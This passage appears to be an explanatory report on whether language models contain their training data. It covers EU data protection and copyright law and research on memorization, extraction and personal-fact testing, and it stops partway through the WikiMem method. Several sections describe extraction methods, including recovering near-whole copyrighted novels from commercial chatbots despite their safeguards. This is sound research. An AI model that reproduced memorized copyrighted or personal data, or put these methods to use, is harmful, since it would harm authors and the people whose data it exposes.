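# Do AI models contain the data they were trained on? The technical evidence and the law

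## What does it mean to say that a model contains its training data?

A large language model, the part of a chatbot that writes the text, is a file of numbers. Its developer produces those numbers by running a training program on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. Data protection authorities, courts and researchers disagree about whether the finished file holds any of that writing. This matters in practice because European law places duties on those who hold information about people and on those who copy protected works.

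Suppose someone asks a chatbot, with its web search switched off, for the date of birth of a named schoolteacher who is not a public figure. The chatbot gives the correct date, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. Is the date in the model? If it is, someone presumably has a duty to the teacher, such as giving her a copy of the data they hold about her or deleting it. That duty could fall on the company that trained the model, the company that runs the chatbot, or anyone who has downloaded the model.

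A similar dispute arose in practice in April 2024, when the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong (*ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, 2024). Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that blocking answers to prompts containing his name would also block all other information about him. The Irish regulator passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units in January 2025, and noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending late that year.

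### From text to numbers

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a long series of calculations that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The weights, also known as parameters, are the adjustable numbers in those calculations, and they start out random. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The program never copies a sentence into the model's file, so anything that remains of a sentence is there through its contribution to these adjustments.

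To write an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the arithmetic again. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, give an example with GPT-J, a small open model: after the words "The last name of the president of the USA is", it continues with "Trump". The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and everything before it:

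P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Small differences in the probability of each token have a large effect on the probability of a whole passage. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model will produce the whole passage about one time in three, compared with about one time in a thousand if each has a probability of 0.5.

The chatbot's operator adds several things to the model: standing instructions, filters on the question and the answer, often a web search that pastes its results into the prompt, and sometimes a store of past conversations. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing that store, which chatbot companies sell as "memory", with anything in the weights. An operator can open the store and delete an entry, but can't do that with the weights. The teacher's date might therefore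 come from a web page or an old conversation even if the weights hold nothing about her. This is why the example has web search switched off, and a careful tester would switch off the memory feature too. A filter can also hide a date that the model would readily produce from its weights. The block that OpenAI described to Schrems would have left the weights unchanged.

The training data are separate from both the model and the chatbot. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the DPC (2026), recorded a settlement in which a company searched its training data for a complainant's email address, did not find it, and promised to filter that person's data out of future training runs. Neither step changes a model the company has already trained.

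### Four meanings of "contain"

In the most literal sense, a file contains a date if someone can open the file and read the date there, as in a spreadsheet. A model's weights contain no such readable record. In *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an analysis published by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, the lawyer David Rosenthal grants that anyone looking inside a model will find a dictionary of tokens and a great many numbers. People who deny that models hold personal data tend to rely on this literal sense of "contain". According to Nolte and colleagues, they include the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark, which argue that training turns the data into abstract mathematical representations and probability weights.

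A file can contain a record in the sense that someone can rebuild the record from it. A JPEG contains a photograph in this sense, even though it is unreadable until a program decodes it. Nolte and colleagues use this sense when they argue that some language models are themselves personal data. They point out that the format of the information makes no difference under data protection law. They also compare training to ZIP compression, which is less convincing because a ZIP file always gives back the whole original, while training loses most of the detail and what comes back depends on the prompt. The VISCHER analysis correctly notes that a model far smaller than its training text cannot hold all of it, but this does not settle whether the model holds one particular date.

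Another view considers only what the model does, not what is inside the file. On this view, a model contains the date if some suitable prompt makes the date a likely continuation. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American copyright law to adopt roughly this view, finding a copy of a work in a model only where it is straightforward to get the work out, though they think this would be unsatisfying as policy. The VISCHER analysis uses a narrower version, in which the prompt has to be one that the model's users are reasonably likely to type. The same model can then contain personal data for one user and none for another.

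Finally, a model may hold only a general pattern that lets it guess. If a company forms all its email addresses from first name and surname, a person or a model that has seen a few can guess the rest. Developers who say that their models learn patterns rather than facts are relying on this sense. In 2024 Rosenthal asked GPT-4o, then a current OpenAI model, for Schrems's birthday at three settings of "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens. The month and year stayed the same, but the day changed each time. Rosenthal concluded that the model held the month and year and was guessing the day. By contrast, he thought the models plainly contained Donald Trump's full birth date. Yet when he asked about "Maximilian" instead of "Max" Schrems, the model gave one day with fairly high probability, and he concluded that it did contain this date after all. Because the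 result depended on which first name he used, a handful of prompts is weak evidence of what a model contains.

Much of the public argument confuses these meanings. Showing that a model contains no readable record doesn't refute the claim that the record can be rebuilt. A correct answer alone doesn't show that the model rebuilt the record either, because it could be a lucky guess. A model that had the teacher's month and year right would guess the correct day about one time in thirty.

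### Memorization and extraction

Researchers use "memorization" to mean a lasting imprint of specific training data in a model's weights, beyond what general patterns would let the model produce. Lemley and Cooper describe it as an imprint strong enough that it can be possible to reproduce the data in the model's outputs, and they stress that the word is technical shorthand and does not imply any likeness to a student cramming for an exam. Extraction means getting the model to output the memorized data, either verbatim or near-verbatim, with only small differences from the original under some stated measure. Researchers can observe extraction directly, but they have to infer memorization.

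If a model writes out a long and unusual passage from its training data, and neither the prompt nor a web search supplied it, it is fairly safe to infer that the model contains the passage, because guessing is not a plausible explanation. The reverse inference, that a model doesn't contain a passage because it fails to produce it, is less safe. How much text researchers have recovered this way varies a great deal by model and method. Short items such as dates need more care because a model could guess them.

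Failure to extract a passage is only weak evidence that the model doesn't contain it, because extraction can fail for reasons unrelated to what the weights hold. The tester may simply be unlucky. If a passage comes out on average once in a thousand tries, a tester who makes a hundred tries has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The prompt also matters. KC and colleagues note that a model more readily completes a text when the prompt supplies more of its beginning, so a tester without the opening lines is at a disadvantage. On a public chatbot, a filter may also remove the passage before anyone sees it. Testers with black-box access can only send queries, but those with white-box access can inspect the weights and the model's internal activity, so they can calculate the probability of a passage instead of waiting for it to appear. Even they have to choose a prompt, though, and nobody can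 try them all.

Showing that the teacher's record was in the training data does not settle the matter either. Membership inference estimates whether a given item was in the training data, typically by comparing the model's confidence on that item with its confidence on items it has not seen. A positive result can be revealing. As KC and colleagues point out, anyone who learns that a hospital's model was trained on someone's record learns that this person was a patient. But the result does not show that anyone could extract the record's contents from the model.

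### The legal terms

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies to personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (Korff, 2025, quotes the full definition). This covers information about people who can be identified only indirectly, for example through a number or a location. The information can be public, so the teacher's date of birth qualifies even if she once put it on a public page. It can also be inaccurate, but whether pure inventions count is disputed. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, asks whether every false statement that an AI system makes up about a real person is personal data. The question arises from a second noyb complaint, about a ChatGPT answer that falsely claimed a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children.

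Processing is almost anything one can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, retrieving, disclosing and erasing it. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how this happens. Under the principle of accountability, the controller must be able to show that it complies, which bears on who has to produce evidence about a model. People have a right of access to the data a controller holds about them, a right to rectification of inaccurate data and, under certain conditions, a right to erasure.

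None of this applies if the data are anonymous. PANELFIT's *Definition of Anonymous* defines data as anonymous exactly when they are not personal. Under the test in Recital 26 of the GDPR's preamble, what matters is whether the controller, or anyone else, has a means of working out who the person is and is reasonably likely to use it. Freshfields, a law firm, lists the relevant factors: the properties of the data, the available and foreseeable technology, the cost, time and labour of identification, and any legal or practical barriers. In draft guidelines on anonymisation, the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2026), in which the national authorities agree common positions, includes means that only a third party can supply. It judges how likely those means are to be used from the standpoint of the particular entity concerned.

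Applied to a model, Recital 26 makes the legal question more about what someone could realistically get out of it. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB likewise asked how likely it is that personal data will come out, through deliberate extraction or ordinary queries. So a model could, at least in principle, have memorized the teacher's date in the researchers' sense and still be legally anonymous, if nobody has a realistic way to extract it. Rosenthal compares this to a vault where no one with access has the key, which for a model is the prompt. The comparison works better for a company that uses a model to summarise invoices than for a public chatbot, whose users can type whatever they like.

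The definition is under negotiation. The European Commission proposed narrowing it in November 2025. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed to keep the existing wording and that the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

Copyright law concerns copies rather than people. In EU law, reproduction means copying all or part of a work, by any means and in any form. It generally requires the rightholder's permission unless an exception applies.

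### What turns on the answer

If the teacher's date is in the weights as personal data, her rights apply to the weights, but nobody quite knows how a controller would honour them. For access, Nolte and colleagues suggest that the controller run structured prompts about her, or let her propose her own, and tell her plainly that the result is approximate and incomplete. Erasure is harder. They write that retraining a large model from scratch can cost millions of dollars in energy alone, and that methods for removing single items are not ready. They tested one such method by editing GPT-J to name Macron as president of the USA. The original prompt then produced "Macron", but a reworded question still produced "Trump". This was one edit to one small model, but it illustrates how an operator could wrongly believe that a fact was gone.

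If the date is not in the weights, the teacher has no claim on the model file itself, but her rights still apply to any copy of her data in the training set and to stored conversations about her. The chatbot's answer can also be personal data, even if the model guessed it. Rosenthal, who doubts that the model held Schrems's exact birthday, accepts this for public chatbots.

Developers also publish weights on sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. Nolte and colleagues argue that if a model is personal data, then uploading, downloading, storing and fine-tuning it (training it further on new material) are all processing, and each needs a legal basis. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The VISCHER analysis treats much the same consequence as a reason to reject the premise,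 since it would make everyone who stores a model a controller, including the many people who don't know they are storing one. Nolte and colleagues reply that a law still applies when it is hard to follow. They are right about that, but showing that any given model meets the definition of personal data requires evidence about the model.

Copyright raises the same problem, because if a model's weights contain a copy of a song, the weights are themselves a copy of that song wherever they are stored or sent. Courts have disagreed about whether weights can contain a copy. Lemley and Cooper contrast a Munich court, which found song lyrics in OpenAI's model, with a London court, which found no copy of Getty's photographs in an image generator.

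Some companies use a model that somebody else trained. Rosenthal argues that training and use are separate activities with separate controllers, so a developer's unlawful collection of data does not make every later use of the model unlawful. He allows an exception where the personal data themselves pass to the user, which again depends on what the weights contain. A business that sends queries to a model on a supplier's servers has a fairly strong argument that it never held the teacher's date. A business that has downloaded the weights and runs the model itself has to argue that the date is not in them, or that nobody is reasonably likely to extract it.

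## How much training text can be recovered from a model?

A model's weights take up a fixed amount of space, which limits how much training text they can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that limit. They first distinguished two kinds of information that weights retain from training. Generalization is information about language and the world, such as grammar or the rules of arithmetic. Unintended memorization is information about particular training texts beyond those general patterns. Suppose a training text asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that can do the arithmetic will produce the answer even if it has retained nothing of that text.

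The measurement relies on a link between prediction and compression. A program can use a model's predictions to compress a text, and the result takes up about −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability that the model assigns to the text. Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for the general patterns:

unintended memorization of a text ≈ log₂ P(text | trained model) − log₂ P(text | reference model)

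One measure of memorization compares the probability a trained model gives a text with the probability a reference model gives it. If the trained model makes the text a thousand times more probable, it has memorized about ten bits of it. If the reference model predicts the text better, the amount memorized counts as zero. Memorization in this sense is a matter of degree, so a model can hold a few bits of a sentence without being able to write it out.

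To measure the most a model can memorize, researchers trained models on random sequences of tokens, which have no general patterns to learn. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried exactly 11 bits. As the training sets grew, the total each model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The models in this experiment were tiny, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The paper also includes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only to test a prediction about membership inference.

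Other experiments have produced lower figures. Song and Ye (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026) took the same general approach but had small models learn random answers to four-token inputs, and got about 0.785 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026) trained small models on random subject-relation-object facts and got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits on their larger sets of facts. They note that Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found about 2 bits with invented biographies when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it saw each one 100 times. So the figure depends on what the model has to store and how thoroughly it is trained. Morris and colleagues describe their measurements as a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible weights.

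These figures still allow a rough estimate. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta used in much of the research on extraction, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could hold 252 billion bits (31.5 gigabytes), or roughly 0.017 bits per training token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. The estimate is an extrapolation, since the model is 3,500 times larger than the largest one whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured. But even if every bit of the full 140-gigabyte file, at 16 bits per weight, stored training text, there would be less than 0.08 bits per token, so a model like this cannot hold more than a small fraction of its training text.

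A single book, however, takes up very little space. *The Great Gatsby* is about 271,000 characters long, or roughly 271 kilobytes uncompressed, so 31.5 gigabytes could hold more than 100,000 books of that length. An average of 0.017 bits per token could describe a model that holds a trace of everything, or one that holds some books whole and nothing of most others. The average therefore can't be used to rule out the presence of a particular text.

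### Calculating the chance of extraction

Researchers check whether a model contains a particular text by trying to extract it. Carlini and colleagues first demonstrated in 2021 that large language models can reproduce passages of their training data verbatim, according to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026). *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the early attacks needed only black-box access and recovered hundreds of sequences, some rare and sensitive. Lemley and Cooper cite estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The range is wide partly because researchers measure memorization in different ways.

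The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50, which is about 38 words. The software usually picks the most probable next token every time (greedy decoding), so the result is a single yes or no. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this misses a good deal of memorized text. In one of their examples, the open model Pythia 12B matched the first 36 tokens of the ending, but the correct next token was only the second most probable. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different token, the rest of the output diverged from the original, and the model failed the test. When the software instead chose among the likely tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, each attempt had a 16.2% chance of producing the exact ending,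 so six or seven attempts would probably produce it at least once.

Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate a probability instead. Multiplying the next-token probabilities over the whole ending gives p, the chance that the model produces it in one try. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

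Suppose that every token in a 50-token ending has a probability of 0.9. The probability of generating the whole ending in one try is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and it takes about 580 tries to have a 95% chance of generating it at least once. A 100-token ending with the same probability per token takes about 113,000 tries.

Researchers can calculate a model's chance of reproducing a passage instead of prompting it repeatedly. Running the known text through the model once gives the probability of each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole passage. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones. The method requires the model's token probabilities, which users of commercial chatbots generally can't see.

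Counting only exact matches also understates what a model can reproduce. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) counted a 50-token ending as near-verbatim if at most five single-token changes, insertions or deletions would turn it into the original. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training set. The greedy test for exact matches succeeded on 0.61% of the passages. Calculating probabilities raised this to 1.42%, and allowing near-verbatim endings raised it to 2.57%, more than four times the greedy result. Many of the differences from the original text are trivial. For example, Llama 2 70B never reproduced one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but 77.7% of the time it produced the passage with an extra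 space after a dash.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

A high probability does not prove memorization on its own, because some text is easy to predict. Morris and colleagues argue that output alone does not prove it either, because people can get a language model to output almost any string. They tested this by training small models on web text. When the training set contained very few passages, they could extract all of them. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell until it almost equalled the rate on passages that the models had never seen. They concluded that when a training set is large enough and has no duplicates, generalization accounts for every successful extraction.

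This conclusion fits their experiment but does not carry over easily to commercial training. They removed duplicates with great care and used passages of only 64 tokens, whereas real training sets contain some texts many times. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) add that some of the supposedly unseen passages may have had near-duplicates in the training data. Cooper and Swanberg's team agree, though, that an extraction rate means little without a comparison. In their deliberately silly example, a chatbot told to repeat a passage will repeat training text and new text equally well.

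They also tried a published method for finding a short prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation. With Llama 2 13B, it worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked just as well on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model was trained. Success with this method therefore cannot show that the model memorized Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

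To distinguish memorized text from predictable text, researchers can run the same extraction test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. They then count a passage as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives any of the unseen text. A test of OLMo 2 32B used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. With 10-token endings, the model exactly reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary predictability. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and about 0.04%. The second figure came from a single passage that was thought to be unseen but turned out to be in the training data.

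An exact match of 50 tokens is strong evidence of memorization, but a match of ten tokens is weak evidence unless the tester also knows how often the model correctly completes text it wasn't trained on. A date of birth is even shorter, so tests for facts about individuals need a different design.

Ideal comparison texts do not always exist. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, for example, so a tester would have to compare his Sherlock Holmes stories with recent mysteries by other writers. That looser comparison would support a weaker claim.

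### Recovering whole books

Authors suing AI companies have called language models giant copying machines, while the companies say the models contain only statistical correlations. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested these claims book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They took 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. They drew half at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors in a lawsuit against Meta. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on 14 open models, using 394 days of processor time.

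For each book, the study moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each passage, it calculated the probability that the model would produce the second 50 tokens given the first 50. It counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. It then measured how much of the book lay within at least one extracted passage.

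The researchers checked in two ways that this threshold was high enough. First, they ran the procedure on Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it found only four short stretches, all of them widely copied quotations such as verses from the King James Bible. Second, they tested the Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came near the threshold. In one such novel, the most probable passage fell short by about 13 orders of magnitude.

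Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, as far as this method could detect. Llama 3.1 70B was the most striking exception. Its average extraction rate over random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, but it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The following figures from Cooper and colleagues compare that Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. They show the share of each book within passages at or above a given probability.

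| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

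All three models had Books3 in their training data. The 0.6% average is correct but useless for assessing Harry Potter, and treating the Harry Potter result as typical would be equally misleading.

These numbers describe 50-token pieces, and to get each piece the tester has to supply the 50 tokens before it. Recovering half a book this way requires the other half, so it is not a practical way to pirate one. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to get the whole of *Harry Potter* out of Llama 3.1 70B in one go. They gave the model only the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using a decoding method that tracks several likely continuations at once. The only other help was a chapter heading whenever the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter. The model produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.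 Most of the remaining differences were in spacing, capitals and the marking of italics. For this model and this book, it is hard to argue that the text is not in the weights. Cooper and colleagues present the result as proof that this can happen and say that it is not representative of most other books they tested.

The results for other books depend more on prompt length. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The weights were the same in both tests, so the lower figure understated how much of the book they contained. But the researchers could not extract some parts of Coates's book at any length they tried, and longer prompts made no difference for the novel published after training.

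### Memorized but out of reach

The 0.1% threshold was deliberately cautious. In a 2026 paper, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested how much lower it could go. They matched each of four books in Llama's training data with a recent book by the same author that the model cannot have seen, pairing *The Hunger Games*, for example, with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed quotations of older material from each newer book, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, and found the highest probability the model assigned to any remaining passage. These maxima ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token ending. By this reasoning, a passage from the older book is memorized if its probability is higher than the maximum for the newer one.

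By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Coates's book, and effectively none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. Each threshold is based on a single comparison book, so passages just above it are weak evidence of memorization. But 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed when the required probability was 100,000 times higher.

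Hardly any of this text could be extracted in practice. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison and is also almost certain to appear within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies drops from 68.5% to 12.3%, or to 18.7% if near-verbatim copies count.

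Two estimates of how much of *The Da Vinci Code* is in this model are therefore defensible, and the larger is more than three times the smaller. The larger estimate describes what training left in the weights. The smaller one is closer to what would matter under a legal test based on how much text someone could realistically extract, although a user with a different kind of prompt might extract more than the calculation assumes.

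### Commercial and newer models

Companies add safeguards to their commercial models to stop them from reciting copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The study used 13 books, 11 of them in copyright in the United States, and most were titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. It counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words, which is much stricter than the usual 50 tokens.

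Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their highest result for a copyrighted novel. They recovered 76.8% of the same book from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They also recovered more than 94% of *1984* and of two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the experiments, however, recovered 10% of a book or less. To check for false positives, the researchers tested a novel published in July 2025, after training had ended, and recovered none of it from any of the models.

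A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% recovered from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 was about 3,700. The longest near-verbatim stretch, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 9,070 words. By comparison, the longest exact string that Nasr and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT in 2023 was a little over 4,000 characters. A model can also produce text that resembles a book without copying it. GPT-4.1 produced pages of material with the characters and plot of *A Game of Thrones*, but none of it matched the original closely enough to count.

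These results can't be used to rank the four models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and mostly reported the single run that recovered the most text. The low figure for GPT-4.1 reflects its refusals at least as much as its weights, because the model stopped at the end of the first chapter and yielded more when the researchers started from later chapters. Little can be concluded about books in general from a sample of 13, most of them chosen because another model had memorized them. The study does show that a whole novel can be recovered from a commercial model despite its safeguards. The recovered amounts are a minimum for what the models memorized, since black-box testers can't calculate the probability of a passage that never appears.

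All four models are now more than a year old, and there is less published evidence about their successors. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* reports one sign that the problem persists: in 2026, OpenAI withdrew SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used programming test, after finding that leading models reproduced its official solutions verbatim or nearly so. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) includes results for OLMo 3, the open model that succeeded OLMo 2. Given the opening of a document from its training data, OLMo 3 produced the correct next 50 tokens in 1.28% of attempts, and it did so at least once in ten attempts for 1.8% of the openings. These rates are in the same range as those for OLMo 2, but the two studies used different texts and methods, so comparing them can't show whether memorization has risen or fallen.

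### What makes a model memorize a text

Repetition has the clearest effect. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* tested Comma, another open model, on 1,000 passages and counted how often each occurred in the training data. Comma produced the correct continuation in 2.15% of attempts overall, but the rate rose sharply for the most repeated passages. It was 0.9% for the 938 passages that occurred once, 1.1% for the 36 that occurred two to nine times, and 48.5% for the 26 that occurred ten times or more. Those 26 passages account for about three-fifths of the successful attempts. With so few of them, the 48.5% figure is imprecise, and frequently repeated text may also be formulaic and easier to guess, but the increase is far too large to be due to chance.

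A model can memorize passages from a book even if its developer never included the book in the training data, because other sources may quote them. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models in their study of books had all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that appear all over the web. Verses from the King James Bible turned up in the test of Phi 4 in the same way. Searching the training data for the book itself would not find passages quoted in other sources.

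Larger models also memorize more. In the near-verbatim tests on *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues could extract 240 passages from the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, 535 from the 13-billion model and 4,324 from the 70-billion model. The largest model thus yielded 18 times as many passages as the smallest, though it was only ten times the size. The capacity experiments may explain why. Song and Ye found that the time a small model needs to memorize random data depends mainly on the share of its capacity that the data fill, and rises steeply with that share. According to their formula, data that fill a tenth of the capacity take about 37 passes through the training set, and data that fill four-tenths take about 1,000. A given book fills a smaller share of a larger model, so the larger model should need fewer repetitions to memorize it. It is a guess that this also holds for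 ordinary text in models thousands of times larger.

Model size and repetition in the training data only partly explain how much a model memorizes. At the 50% threshold, the smaller Pythia 12B reproduced slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did, though the amounts were tiny for both. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9% from DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% from Qwen 2.5 72B, two Chinese models of similar size. Within the Llama family, newer versions generally memorized more of particular books than older ones of about the same size. The developers' training choices must account for some of these differences. Removing duplicates from the training data, for example, is known to reduce memorization. But Cooper and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why a model memorizes one text and not another, so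 nobody can reliably tell from a model's size and training data whether it holds a particular book without testing it on that book.

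## How can one test whether a model holds facts about a particular person?

Extraction tests like those that recovered whole books check whether a model continues a known text word for word. They are a poor test of whether a model holds the schoolteacher's date of birth. A school website, a club newsletter and a birthday message may each word the date differently, and a model could learn it from all three without being able to reproduce any of them.

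A correct answer is also hard to interpret. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways a model can produce one. It may have memorized a specific record, inferred the fact from cues in the prompt, combined indirect clues from its training data, or given the answer that is true of most people. The answer looks the same in all four cases, so its value as evidence depends on how easy it was to guess. The paper puts the chance of guessing a full date of birth at less than 1 in 35,000, which assumes no knowledge of the person's age. Someone who can place the teacher's birth within a ten-year span has a chance of about 1 in 3,650, but a correct date is still much stronger evidence than a correct gender or native language.

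Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three multilingual models of up to 13 billion parameters on email addresses and phone numbers from their public training data, in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that preceded each email address in that data, the largest model completed 527 addresses, or 1.08%. In those cases the prompt already revealed about 90% of the address on average, by their measure of shared characters, compared with 50% in the failures. When they excluded prompts that revealed half or more of the address, almost no successes remained. The models also completed addresses that were not in their training data if the prompt revealed enough. Many of the phone numbers they completed followed a fax number that differed by only one or two digits.

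Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated how much personal data models memorize. Their warning about cues is sound, but their filter also excludes any address that a model has memorized but could also have guessed. The models they tested are also small by current standards.

### Ranking a true value against false ones

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) presents WikiMem, a test that does not depend on any one wording. Its facts come from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. Each fact consists of a person, a property and a value, such as "Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris". Staufer kept 243 properties that Wikidata records for at least 100 people, including occupation, blood type and criminal convictions, and generated 5,650 template sentences to express them.

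The test completes a sentence about a named person with the true value, then with each of 100 false values taken at random from other people's entries. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each version. It repeats this with ten paraphrases of the sentence, because small changes in wording can change the result.

Raw probabilities would favour common values, since "Paris" is a likely birthplace for anyone. WikiMem therefore corrects for what the model predicts for "This person", and for what it predicts for scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". For a value v, the score is in effect

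score(v) = [log P(v | name) − log P(v | "This person")] − [average log P(v | scrambled names) − log P(v | "This person")]

Staufer gives both corrections equal weight, so the "This person" terms cancel out. The result measures how much more probable the value is after the real name than after scrambled versions of it.

Suppose the teacher is called Anna Lindner and was born in Graz, and a tester compares Graz with 20 other towns. The numbers in this example are invented. The logarithms are to base 2, so an increase of one point doubles the probability.

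| Town | After "This person" | After scrambled names | After "Anna Lindner" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graz (true) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Vienna | 2% | 8% | 16% | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Each of 19 others | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Graz has the highest score, so WikiMem counts the fact as memorized for this sentence. Luck alone would put the true town first one time in 21. WikiMem also measures the strength of the association, as the number of standard deviations by which Graz's margin exceeds the average margin. Graz leads by 2 points, Vienna trails the top score by 2, and the other 19 towns trail it by 3. The average of these 21 margins is −2.71 and their standard deviation is 1.08, so the strength is (2 + 2.71) / 1.08, or about 4.4.

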